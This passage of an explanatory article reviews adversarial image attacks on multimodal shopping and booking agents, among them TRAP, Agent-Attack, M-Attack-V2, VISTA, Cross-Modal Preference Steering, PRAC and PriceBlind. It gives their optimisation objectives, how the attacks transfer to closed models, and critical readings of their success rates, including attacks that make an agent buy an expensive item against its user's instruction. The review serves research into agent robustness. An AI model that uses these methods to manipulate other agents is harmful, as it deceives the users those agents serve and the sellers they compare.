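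More weight on the distinctive term hurt the attack even more, lowering success to between 65% and 88%. TRAP apparently works better when it is allowed to change the features that make the object recognisable. This is a serious drawback for a seller, whose photo has to show the product the buyer will receive. More weight on LPIPS made almost no difference.

The later version also tested stronger defences than noise. With MirrorCheck, a method for detecting adversarial images, TRAP's success rate was still between 82% and 100% on the same four models. On Robust-LLaVA, a model whose encoder was trained to resist small pixel changes, the success rate was 92% without MirrorCheck and 74% with it.

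TRAP's success rate was much lower on e-commerce pages, at 51%. If that test used the same criterion and 100 trials, a picture exactly as attractive as its rivals would have scored nearly as well in a single set.

### The re-test in a mock shop

Seip and Hein included TRAP among the comparison attacks in their five-product mock shop. They tested each altered picture 25 times, with balanced positions, under each of five sets of agent instructions. Agents chose the products with TRAP's pictures 17.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.7% for the original photos. Seip and Hein write that agents avoided the pictures because they often looked unnatural.

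Each cell shows the selection rate with the original photo, followed by the rate with TRAP's picture.

| Model | Reasoning, general instructions | Reasoning, instructions from existing agents | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% → 12.6% | 20.8% → 11.7% | 20.2% → 19.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% → 19.2% | 23.3% → 20.4% | 23.0% → 20.2% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% → 16.5% | 17.3% → 15.2% | 20.1% → 19.4% |
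| EvoCUA | 21.6% → 17.0% | 21.3% → 17.6% | 19.9% → 18.6% |

The rate fell in all 12 cases. It barely changed for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL when they acted without reasoning, but in that setting both models chose almost entirely by position. The largest drop was for Qwen3-VL with reasoning, which chose TRAP's pictures little more than half as often as the originals. Most of the competing attacks had to stay within a budget of 8/255. TRAP had no such limit, yet it still did worse than leaving the photo unchanged.

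The difference in starting images could explain much of the gap between the two papers. Redrawing can improve a deliberately poor picture much more than a real product photo, where it can easily introduce odd folds or a garbled logo.

The task also differs, because a model asked for the most desired picture in a strip can choose whatever looks striking, while one asked to buy a T-shirt needs a believable photo of a T-shirt. The shopping model also sees each product's name and brand, which the new picture may no longer match.

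The altered picture covers about 7% of the screenshot on the shop page, compared with a quarter of the image in the strip. Whatever quality TRAP adds must therefore influence the agent at a much smaller size, alongside text and the record of the agent's earlier steps. The fall to 51% on e-commerce pages in TRAP's own tests also suggests that this setting is harder.

The choice of competitors also matters. In the strip test, the search keeps pictures that do well against three particular competitors, and the final score uses the same three. Seip and Hein drew new competitors at random from the same category, as a real shop might. Close substitutes give an agent fewer reasons to choose on looks alone, but they also allow a small advantage to decide the choice.

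Differences between the models may explain part of the gap. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, so it fits TRAP's assumptions better than the newer models in the shop do. But TRAP also reports success on Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP-style encoder, so the encoder probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Finally, the two papers count success differently. In the shop, the true selection rates of TRAP's pictures averaged 17.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across products. Many individual pictures must therefore have exceeded the even share of 20%, which TRAP's criterion would count as a success. Many unaltered photos would also meet that criterion.

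*Visual Persuasion* showed that redrawing a photo with a newer image editor can sway an agent's choice, so TRAP might do well in the shop with a better generator. But that editor followed written instructions and didn't optimise a CLIP embedding, so any improvement in TRAP could come entirely from the better picture rather than from optimising the embedding.

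## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

A seller usually doesn't know which model a shopper's agent runs on. Even a seller who does know can't read the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. TRAP gets around this by showing finished pictures to the agent and keeping the one the agent picks most often. In most other attacks on closed models, the attacker develops the image on open models and relies on its effect transferring to the closed one.

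### Why an edit can transfer

Suppose that the surrogate has a gradient *g*ᵢ for pixel value *i*, and the agent's encoder has a gradient *h*ᵢ. The attacker can see only *g*, so it moves each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of *g*ᵢ. For small changes, the similarity to the target concept in the agent's encoder then changes by about

$$\Delta_{\text{victim}}\approx\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$$

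Every pixel value on which the two gradients have the same sign adds to this sum, and every other value subtracts from it. If all the *h*ᵢ have the same size and the signs agree for a share *q* of the values, the edit has 2*q* − 1 times the effect of one computed on the agent's encoder. At 50% agreement, it has no effect. At 55%, it has a tenth of the full effect. In the earlier illustration with 150,528 pixel values, a perfectly aligned edit was 388 times as effective as random noise, so an edit with 55% agreement would still be about 39 times as effective as noise. An edit can therefore transfer when the signs agree only slightly more often than chance, and a larger budget can make up for some of the lost effect.

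Different encoders can respond to an image in similar ways because their developers train them on overlapping collections of web images, often with an objective like CLIP's, so the encoders learn to rely on similar features. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this when they searched for a single pattern of pixel changes that would disrupt CLIP encoders when added to any photo. Their only criterion was that the pattern push photos away from their original embeddings. The resulting patterns looked like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, while those for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resembled such images. An encoder's weak points therefore depend partly on its training data, which other developers may also have used.

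### Why it can fail

An edit can lose its effect when the photo shifts, even if the encoder stays the same. Vision transformers, the type of encoder in most VLMs, cut an image into patches on a fixed grid. If the photo shifts by a few pixels, each patch contains a different set of pixels, and the attention between patches changes too. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took two random crops of the same picture, kept the target fixed, and compared the gradients in the region that both crops covered. The cosine similarity between the gradients fell below 0.1 once this shared region was less than 80% of the crops' combined area. The gradients stayed consistent in ResNet-50, an older network that slides small filters across the image instead of using a grid of patches.

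Patch boundaries fall on different parts of the photo whenever a screenshot shows it at a new size or position, or the agent's model resizes the whole screenshot. They also differ if the agent's patches are 14 or 16 pixels wide and the surrogate's are 32.

Transfer also depends on the type of encoder. Huang and colleagues found that edits computed on convolutional networks such as ResNet worked poorly against vision transformers, but edits computed on vision transformers transferred to convolutional networks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, compared ten encoders on the same image and found that they attended to noticeably different regions. An attacker who concentrates changes in the regions the surrogate attends to may therefore alter parts of the image that matter little to the agent.

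Commercial models seem to be harder targets than open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that plain transfer is less effective against them, so its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 combine several surrogates with randomly varied inputs.

### Many surrogates

An attacker who uses a single surrogate can end up exploiting quirks that no other model has. If the edit has to work on an ensemble, meaning many surrogate encoders at once, it has to rely more on features they share.

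Huang and colleagues drew surrogates from pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP-style encoders, computed one pattern from each pool with a budget of 12/255, and tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the pools. They measured damage as the share of its original accuracy that an encoder lost. Patterns from larger pools did more damage, though each increase in pool size evidently added less than the one before. When the encoders sorted pictures into categories, the average loss was 48.4% with a single surrogate, 69.2% with the pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64.

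The method also uses only a few of the 64 encoders at each step, which reduces the computation. It favours those that the pattern has fooled least so far. With the smallest pool, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8. Huang and colleagues credit their rule for choosing encoders with much of the success, but choosing them at random gave 66.9%, only 2.3 points less. Variety among the surrogate encoders seems to matter more than the rule.

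The pattern from the largest pool also worsened the captions written by open VLMs. On a standard set of everyday photos, it cut the caption quality score by 64% for BLIP-2, 53% for OpenFlamingo, 30% for LLaVA and 29% for MiniGPT-4. All four models date from 2023 and use CLIP-style encoders, so they should be relatively easy targets. The scores measure only how much the captions got worse, and a seller gains nothing from an agent that can no longer tell what a photo shows. Steering a model to a chosen description is harder than damaging its captions.

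### Random crops

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which steers the description by working on small parts of the photo. At each step, it takes a random crop of the photo and a random crop of a target picture, and uses several surrogates to move the first crop toward the second. This spreads the target's details across many parts of the photo. The paper reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, three OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025.

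Random crops make an edit less dependent on one position, but they also make the search erratic. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps of M-Attack had a similarity close to zero, so each step largely ignored the direction of the one before. Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops before each step. They describe the gradient from one crop as a part μ that all crops share plus a part ξ that is specific to that crop:

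$$\hat g_K=\mu+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k$$

If the crop-specific parts are unrelated, averaging *K* crops divides their variance σ² by *K* and leaves μ unchanged. The expected similarity between two such averages is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(K\|\mu\|^2)}$$

In the experiments, the similarity rose from near zero to about 0.2. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that ten crops were enough, and for ten crops this formula gives 0.2 if single crops have a similarity of 0.024. Averaging ten crops can therefore make a signal usable even if it is barely detectable in one.

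M-Attack-V2 also aims the edit at the target picture together with a few similar pictures, each altered only slightly from step to step. It avoids heavy cropping of the target because, unlike cropping the photo, this changes the goal of the edit, and a bad crop may show only background. M-Attack-V2 also reuses gradients from earlier steps and uses surrogates with different patch sizes, so that the edit doesn't depend on one patch grid.

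### Results on commercial models

The October 2026 revision of the M-Attack-V2 paper covers some of the newest models in any published transfer test. The table compares M-Attack-V2's results with those of the original M-Attack. For an older Claude model, it also includes results from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which tested a different improvement on M-Attack.

| Model | M-Attack | Improved attack | Source of both results |
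|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 7% | 26% | *SGHA-Attack* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | Zhao, Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | Zhao, Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | Zhao, Li and colleagues |

The same method that succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o succeeded 40% of the time on OpenAI's 2026 models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a small open model to alter images and captions, then asked OpenAI's smaller models whether each pair matched. One established attack succeeded on about 69% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but on 33% with GPT-5 Nano and 47% with GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI's newer models seem harder to mislead in this way, but the attacks still often work.

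The two Claude results don't show the opposite trend at Anthropic, because the papers may count success differently. The definition of success can greatly change the reported rate. In the test on Claude 3.5, M-Attack fooled the model 52% of the time but got it to give the intended description only 7% of the time. The improved attack fooled it 67% of the time and got the intended description 26% of the time.

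Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a similarly high best result with VISTA (Vulnerability-Informed Semantic Transfer Attacks). They first hide parts of the photo from a VLM and ask it to describe what remains. They also ask whether the target object is there, then suggest that it is. VISTA allocates more of the pixel budget to the regions that change the answers most when hidden. It takes gradients from several kinds of open encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images without text.

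In one version of VISTA, the attacker queries the model it wants to fool. In the other, it queries an open VLM and never contacts the victim. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first version succeeded up to 97% of the time and the second up to 93%. Although these are best cases rather than averages, the small difference is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that models rely on such different parts of an image that the attacker needs better guidance about where to place the changes. If a different model gives nearly as good guidance as the victim, the models' answers must depend on largely the same regions, even if their attention maps look different.

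The edited images in VISTA have a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image quality, above 30 decibels, so the root-mean-square change per pixel value is below about 8/255. Individual values may change by more, which makes this limit looser than a pixel budget of 8/255.

All these commercial tests measure changes in what the model perceives, by asking it to describe an altered picture or answer a question about it. None measures which product the model picks from a page of competing ones.

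### Agent-Attack and its re-test

An early test of transfer against a web agent came in June 2024, in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, by Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024). They built 200 tasks on copies of a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. In each task, an attacker altered one image to make the agent do something other than what its user wanted, such as reporting the wrong colour for a product or adding a particular item to the cart. The attack on closed models, now usually called Agent-Attack, used four of OpenAI's CLIP encoders and maximised

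$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,t_i\big)-\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,n_i\big)\Big]$$

where *f*ᵢ is the image encoder of model *i*, and *t*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ are its vectors for the wanted and unwanted text. The budget was 16/256, or about 6% of the range. The researchers computed the edit at a reduced resolution of 180 pixels, which proved essential for transfer.

The attack succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o first wrote a caption for each image and then acted on the captions and the screenshot. It changed 38% of the captions as intended, so about half of the altered captions led to the attacker's goal. When the agent worked without captions, the success rate fell to 10%. Captioning gives the model a closer look at the altered image, which took up less than 5% of the pixels in a screenshot.

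Wu and colleagues examined this loss in a simplified test. A 256-pixel altered image on a 512-pixel page, with no text describing the original, misled the model 55% of the time. A 128-pixel image on a 2,048-pixel page misled it 29% of the time without such text and 13% of the time with it. Shops usually put a product name next to each photo, which gives the agent a correct description to weigh against the altered image.

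Agent-Attack, which is based on CLIP, brought no gain in Seip and Hein's mock shop. Agents chose the altered products 19.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% when the images were unaltered. Seip and Hein kept the attack's four CLIP encoders and low resolution but halved the perturbation budget to 8/255. They also helped the attacker by having the agent's own model caption the altered photo every 100 steps and another language model pick the version whose caption best matched the target text. Even so, the rate rose in only two of the 12 combinations of model and instructions, both with GLM-4.6V and both by less than a percentage point.

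The 19% from 2024 was a real effect, because an agent would rarely report a false colour or abandon its user's task by accident. The 19.7% from 2026 is about what chance would produce, since an agent choosing among five suitable products picks the attacker's about one time in five anyway. The re-test therefore found no benefit, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the budget was smaller, the models were newer, and making a T-shirt look "durable" is a subtler aim than making it look like a different colour. Seip and Hein's own attention-based attack, which needs the agent's weights, also stayed within a few points of the clean baseline on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

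### Cross-Modal Preference Steering

Jiang and colleagues designed an attack to change what a model chooses rather than how it describes an image. Their method, Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS), appeared in October 2025 and alters both the photo and the text of a listing. For the photo, CPS uses an ensemble of 19 CLIP-style models (the paper's appendix lists 20) and draws 12 of them at random for each step. The ensemble includes convolutional networks, ordinary vision transformers, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, with input sizes from 224 to 448 pixels. Like M-Attack-V2, CPS averages the gradients over several random crops, so that the edit still works when the image is resized in different ways.

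The attacker maximises a push-pull objective,

$$\mathcal{L}=\|f(x+\delta)-n\|_2-\|f(x+\delta)-t\|_2$$

where *n* is the vector of a negative text and *t* that of the target text. The first term grows as the photo moves away from the negative concept, and the second, with its minus sign, grows as the photo moves closer to the target. The budget is 8/255.

Subtracting one distance from the other may reduce the effect of the modality gap. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so moving a photo equally toward both texts shortens both distances by about the same amount and barely changes the difference. The objective therefore rewards moving the photo toward what distinguishes "a photo of a dog" from "a photo of a cat", rather than into the region where texts lie. Jiang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would help explain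 why their text targets transferred much better than those in the 2023 experiments on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Their larger ensemble is another likely reason.

### The search for concepts

An attacker who wants a cat to pass for a dog knows which texts to use. It is less obvious which concept makes an agent prefer a film or a speaker. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 suggest pairs of target and negative texts, both general ones such as "best choice" and specific ones such as "A vivid poster of a romantic movie". They tested each pair on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The page numbered its items from 1 to 8, and the model had to answer with a single number. Since the researchers could read the probability of every possible answer, they could measure how much an edit helped even when the model's choice stayed the same:

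$$\Delta P=P(\text{target item}\mid x+\delta)-P(\text{target item}\mid x)$$

A greedy search, which keeps each change that improves the result, settled on "Best {category}" as the target text, where {category} is the type of product, and "Skip this" as the negative text. General praise worked better than detailed descriptions of the item. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that VLMs have biases toward such categories, but they publish no selection rates for this pair of texts alone. The search also used a model from the Qwen2.5-VL family, as did one of the agents they later attacked. They name the 32-billion-parameter version, which was the agent itself, in the main text but the 7-billion-parameter version in the appendix. Either way, the results for Qwen are less of a black-box test than those for GPT-4.1.

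In the full attack, GPT-4.1 rewrites the description and proposes new target and negative concepts that fit it. The attacker then updates the photo, shows the listing to the agent, and passes the agent's response back to GPT-4.1 for the next round. The visual concepts can change from round to round, so the final results don't specifically test "Best {category}".

### How much the images add to the text

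In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran 100 rounds for each model on pages of eight films and on pages of eight shop items. They picked the item to promote at random, so its expected selection rate without an attack was about 12.5%. The table shows the selection rate with rewritten text alone and with both changes.

| Model | Films: text | Films: text and image | Shop: text | Shop: text and image |
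|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Text alone raised the rate by about 32 points. Adding the image raised it by a further 0 to 8 points, or 3.5 on average, so about nine tenths of the average gain came from the text.

None of the eight differences is clear on its own. For GPT-4.1 in the shop, the standard error of the gain from 67% to 71% is

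$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{100}+\frac{0.71\times0.29}{100}}\approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points, which is more than the gain itself. Even Qwen's gain of 8 points, the largest in the table, is only 1.2 times its standard error. Across all eight comparisons, the average gain of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 8.

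On the other hand, seven of the eight differences are positive and none is negative. If the images had no effect, all seven would have the same sign only about one time in 64. The two calculations are compatible if both versions of the attack used the same pages and items, because they would then share much of the random variation, and the standard errors above would be too large. The combined attack probably works slightly better than text alone.

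That still wouldn't prove that the pixels caused the improvement. In the combined attack, GPT-4.1 writes the description along with the visual concepts, so the final description may differ from the one in the text-only attack. A clean comparison would keep the final description and swap only the altered photo for the original.

### Changed descriptions and changed choices

With images alone, the difference between perception and preference is large. In the perception test by Jiang and colleagues, which swapped objects in everyday photos, GPT-4o's description changed in the intended way 65.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL's 70% of the time. On GPT-4o, swaps between cats and dogs worked 85% of the time, but swaps between buses and trains worked only half the time. The figures for individual pairs are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 photos per pair. The success criterion was also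 fairly lenient, since a description could count if it merely rejected the original object.

In the image-only choice test, the same method raised GPT-4.1's selection rate by only 7 points, from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19 points, from 6.5% to 25.3%. The simplified test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the method had less effect here than in the perception test because the model saw the photo as a thumbnail, alongside seven rivals and a title that named the product. In the perception test, it saw the photo alone.

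Jiang and colleagues tested Agent-Attack for comparison. GPT-4.1's rate went from 7.1% to 8.2% under that attack, and Qwen's stayed at 4.7%. These results also fit the earlier estimate of 170 trials per condition.

GPT-4.1's clean baseline was therefore 11.8% in the test of CPS and 7.1% in the test of Agent-Attack, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If both baselines came from the same products, they differ by chance, and the best estimate is their average of 9.4%. The rise from that average to 18.8% is hard to attribute to chance, which would produce a difference that large only about once in 400 tests. If the products were different, 18.8% should be compared with 11.8%, and the evidence for an effect on GPT-4.1 remains weak. In that case, the two attacks also weren't tested under the same conditions.

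In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini chose Agent-Attack's images in 18% of 400 rounds, clearly above 12.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large chose them in only 12% of 400 rounds. In the image-only test of CPS, however, Qwen was the more susceptible model, so the published results don't establish which models an altered photo sways most.

The evidence is much stronger for text than for images. Rewriting a description made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini choose a randomly picked item more than half the time, several times the expected rate. The effect was smaller on Qwen2.5-VL, and on Pixtral Large in the shop it was too small to distinguish from chance. For images, CPS shows that an edit computed on open encoders can change how a closed model from 2025 interprets an image. It also shows that such an edit can make Qwen2.5-VL choose a product more often when the edit imitates an attribute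 the user asked for. A seller trying to appeal to GPT-4.1 would gain far more from rewriting the description than from altering the photo. Whether "Best {category}" in the pixels would add anything is still untested.

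## Attacks computed through the agent's own model

A seller who moves a photo toward "best choice" has to guess which concept the agent will favour. An attacker who has the agent's weights doesn't have to guess, because they can compute gradients through the whole model, not just the image encoder. The attacker starts from the agent's choice, such as the sentence announcing its pick, and computes how each pixel value in the photo affects that choice. The search for δ then works as before, but without a target concept.

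The most direct attack of this kind raises the probability of an output that the attacker has written in advance. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of that output, the attacker maximises

$$\sum_{k}\log p\big(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},\ \text{page containing }x+\delta\big)$$

This is difficult with shopping agents because their output usually ends in a click at certain coordinates. The right coordinates for the seller's shirt depend on where the shop places it, which the seller doesn't know. An edit that makes the agent click the third slot will promote a rival's product whenever the shirt appears in another slot.

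### PRAC: capturing the model's attention

The attack by Seip and Hein, PRAC, gets around the coordinates by targeting attention. When a language model writes a token, each of its layers gathers information from the earlier tokens, including those of the screenshot. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

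Here *q* is a vector computed from the model's current position in the text, *k*ᵢ is a vector computed from earlier token *i*, and *m* is the number of entries in each vector. The weights sum to 1, so increasing the attention on one token reduces the total attention on the others.

Let *P* be the tokens of the seller's picture, *V* the tokens of the whole screenshot, and Ψ(*t*, *P*) the total weight that a head gives to the picture while the model writes token *t*. PRAC maximises

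$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|T|\,|S|}\sum_{t\in T}\ \sum_{(h,l)\in S}\log\frac{\Psi^{h,l}(t,P)}{\Psi^{h,l}(t,V)}$$

where *T* is a set of output tokens and *S* a set of heads *h* in layers *l*. The fraction is the picture's share of the attention that the head gives to the page.

The logarithm favours gains across many heads over a large gain in a few. Suppose the picture's share is 0.50 in one head and 0.02 in another. The ordinary average is 0.26, which is higher than if the share were 0.20 in both heads. Averaging the logarithms ranks the two cases by their geometric means, which are √(0.50 × 0.02) = 0.10 and 0.20, so the equal shares score higher.

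The output tokens come from a reference text in which the model recommends the seller's product. To make this text sound natural, Seip and Hein show the model an unaltered page and let it recommend any product. They then replace that product's name with the name of the seller's product and have the model finish the justification. In their example, the text recommends a Nike running shoe for its design, comfort and brand reputation. They keep only the tokens that depend most on the image, and only the attention heads that give the screenshot a meaningful share of their attention.

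This text contains reasoning but no click, so it stays the same wherever the shop puts the product. The attacker knows which tokens the picture occupies on each simulated page and optimizes only for attention to those tokens. When a real agent visits the shop, it works out the click coordinates itself.

The seller controls neither the position nor the distractors, so PRAC averages over both:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{d}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\text{page with }x+\delta\text{ at position }n\text{ among distractors }d\big)\Big]$$

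At each step, the attacker averages the gradients for the five positions. The distractors change slowly, one at a time. Chameleon, an earlier attack that combines a desired output with an attention term, instead draws a new position and new distractors at every step. It reached only 31.1% in Seip and Hein's shop, which they take as evidence that this difference matters. But they also gave Chameleon a budget of 8/255, a quarter of what its developers used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each attack handles positions and distractors.

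The agent's earlier steps affect how well the attack works. By the time the agent reaches the product page, it has opened a browser and searched, and the model still has those screenshots in its context. When Seip and Hein left this history out of the computation, Qwen3-VL's selection rate fell by 13 to 26 percentage points on a subset of 12 pictures. A seller would therefore need to know roughly how agents usually reach the page.

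### Selection rates in the shop and on a booking site

In the five-product shop, PRAC raised the average selection rate from 20.7% to 83.7%. Directly optimising the output reached 61.1%, and visible text reading "Choose this product" reached 35.5%. The table averages each model's results over all five sets of agent instructions.

| Model | Clean baseline | PRAC | Direct output optimisation | Visible text |
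|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 20.3% | 88.7% | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.9% | 79.3% | 57.8% | 41.1% |
| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 97.7% | 81.2% | 22.6% |
| EvoCUA 8B | 20.8% | 69.1% | 54.5% | 38.0% |

Direct optimisation used the same aids as PRAC, including averaging over positions and slowly changing distractors. It does worse partly because some agents don't reason in writing. It works by raising the probability of a written justification, and when Qwen3-VL was told to output only an action, it chose the attack's images just 32.5% of the time. It chose PRAC's images 80.8% of the time in the same setting, even though Seip and Hein computed them from the same kind of justification. PRAC also led by about 30 percentage points when Qwen3-VL did reason in writing, so the lack of written reasoning can't explain the whole gap.

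Halving PRAC's pixel budget from 8/255 to 4/255 lowered its success rate on Qwen3-VL from 98% to between 60% and 64% with reasoning, and from 86% to 36% without, on the same 12 pictures. Seip and Hein didn't tune the attack for the smaller budget, so the 4/255 results may understate what an attacker could do.

PRAC works less well on larger models, though it isn't clear why. The 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL chose its pictures in 93% to 99.5% of trials, and the 32-billion version in 72% to 80%. Seip and Hein suspect that the bigger model needs more optimisation steps, but they didn't run them. Only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5 9B use the standard attention that PRAC targets, but attacking those layers was enough to reach 66.6%.

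On the copy of Airbnb's site, with eight listings, the average rose from 11.2% to 50.5%, and direct optimisation reached 31.2%. That average conceals a wide spread:

| Model | Clean baseline | PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8% | 89.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 13.9% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA 8B | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.8% | 25.5% |

Qwen3-VL was as easy to steer here as in the shop, even though every listing showed a price and a rating. GLM-4.6V and EvoCUA, which resisted best, are the two models that Seip and Hein classify as reasoning models. Prices and ratings may have more influence on a model that reasons at length, but this is only a guess, because the test covered just two models of each type and ten target listings.

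### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Companies often fine-tune an open model for their own agents. To see whether PRAC still works after such training, Seip and Hein tested four publicly available fine-tuned models with pictures computed on the originals. Each cell in the table gives the selection rate on the original model, followed by the rate on the fine-tuned one.

| Fine-tuned model | Original model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
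|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% → 93.3% | 80.8% → 80.0% |
| SEA-LION-VL | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% → 94.0% | 80.8% → 82.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | GLM-4.6V | 78.8% → 79.2% | 78.1% → 80.7% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% → 57.8% | 80.8% → 35.0% |

For three of the four, the attack works as well as it would without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly, so the gradients before and after it should be largely similar.

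Cosmos-Reason2, from Nvidia, is the exception, though its rates are still well above the clean baseline of about 20%. Seip and Hein attribute the drop to how much the fine-tuning altered the original model, but they didn't measure the change in the weights. Their other results suggest that this model may also be harder to sway through a product's picture, whatever the method. When Cosmos-Reason2 reasoned, the rate for the visible words "Choose this product" fell from 55.0% to 34.0%, even though readable text doesn't depend on matching gradients.

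A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning protects an agent. The attacker can also test pictures on the original model before uploading them, and discard any that fail.

### Extra attention or extra appeal

CLIP-based attacks use concept injection, which is meant to make the shirt look better in some respect. Attention capture would instead leave the shirt as it is and reduce the influence of the other four. In practice, it is hard to tell which of these an edit does.

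Seip and Hein measured that PRAC raised the picture's average share of the attention on the page from 6.4% to 21.2%. They also ranked the five products in each trial from most attention (1) to least (5). On unaltered pages, the chosen product had an average rank of 1.43 for Kimi-VL, 1.47 for GLM-4.6V, 1.87 for Qwen3-VL and 2.19 for EvoCUA. They give 2.5 as the average rank if attention and choice were unrelated, but the ranks from 1 to 5 average 3, so the association is stronger than they claim. With PRAC's pictures, the chosen product's average rank fell to between 1.03 and 1.30.

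The attack is better evidence that attention causes the choice than the association on unaltered pages is. A model explaining why it recommends a shoe will attend to the shoe even if other factors settled the choice earlier, so the association doesn't show causation. The attack's objective directly rewards attention but not any output, yet the choices still shift with attention.

Even so, the pixels that attract attention also change what information the tokens carry. The reference text also praises the product, so the search may favour edits that fit the praise. A simple test would be to ask the agent which of the five products to avoid. The agent should name the altered product more often if the edit only captures attention, and less often if it adds appeal. Seip and Hein don't report such a test, or whether the models described the altered products differently.

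The PRAC paper also suggests that PRAC works best on models whose normal choices follow attention most closely. Kimi-VL and EvoCUA, at the two extremes, fit this pattern. But GLM-4.6V's choices follow attention more closely than Qwen3-VL's, yet PRAC worked less well on GLM-4.6V. Four models are too few to establish the pattern.

### PriceBlind: an expensive product for a thrifty user

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, combine direct optimisation with concept injection. Their attack, PriceBlind, is designed to make an agent buy an expensive item when its user has asked for the cheapest. A successful attack therefore makes the agent break a clear instruction, whereas with PRAC all the products suit the user, so any choice is defensible.

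The attacker minimises the sum of an action loss and a second loss that pulls the photo toward cheap goods:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}=-\sum_{m}w_m\log P_m\big(\text{click on target}\mid\text{page containing }x+\delta,\ \text{instruction}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cheap}}=\sum_{m}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,c_m\big)+\beta\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x)\big)\Big]$$

The sums run over the surrogate models *m*, which are Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, and *w*ₘ and β are weights. *c*ₘ is the average embedding of 500 photos of inexpensive goods, such as pens, plastic containers and storage boxes. The action loss falls as the surrogates become more likely to output the coordinates of the expensive item. The cheap-goods loss falls as the photo's embedding moves toward *c*ₘ and away from its original position. Because the target is an average of photo embeddings instead of the embedding of a phrase,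 this loss avoids the gap between image and text embeddings.

The attacker's job is much easier in PriceBlind's setting than in PRAC's. Each of the 200 test pages shows only two items, one at $10 to $50 and the other at $200 to $2,000. The attacker also knows the page layout, or has the exact screenshot that the agent will see, and so can specify the click. The commercial models had to answer in a single turn, with no earlier steps and no chance to check the product page. Qian and Kang acknowledge all of this and describe their results as a controlled benchmark rather than an estimate for live shops.

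Mobile-Agent-v2, which runs on Qwen-VL-Chat, chose the expensive item 82% of the time at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 4% with unaltered photos and 7% with random noise. AppAgent, which runs on LLaVA-1.6, chose it 79% of the time. The table compares Mobile-Agent-v2 with three commercial models from 2024.

| Edit | Mobile-Agent-v2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
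| None | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Visible pop-up | 45% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| PriceBlind computed on Qwen-VL only | 76% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| PriceBlind computed on both surrogates | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

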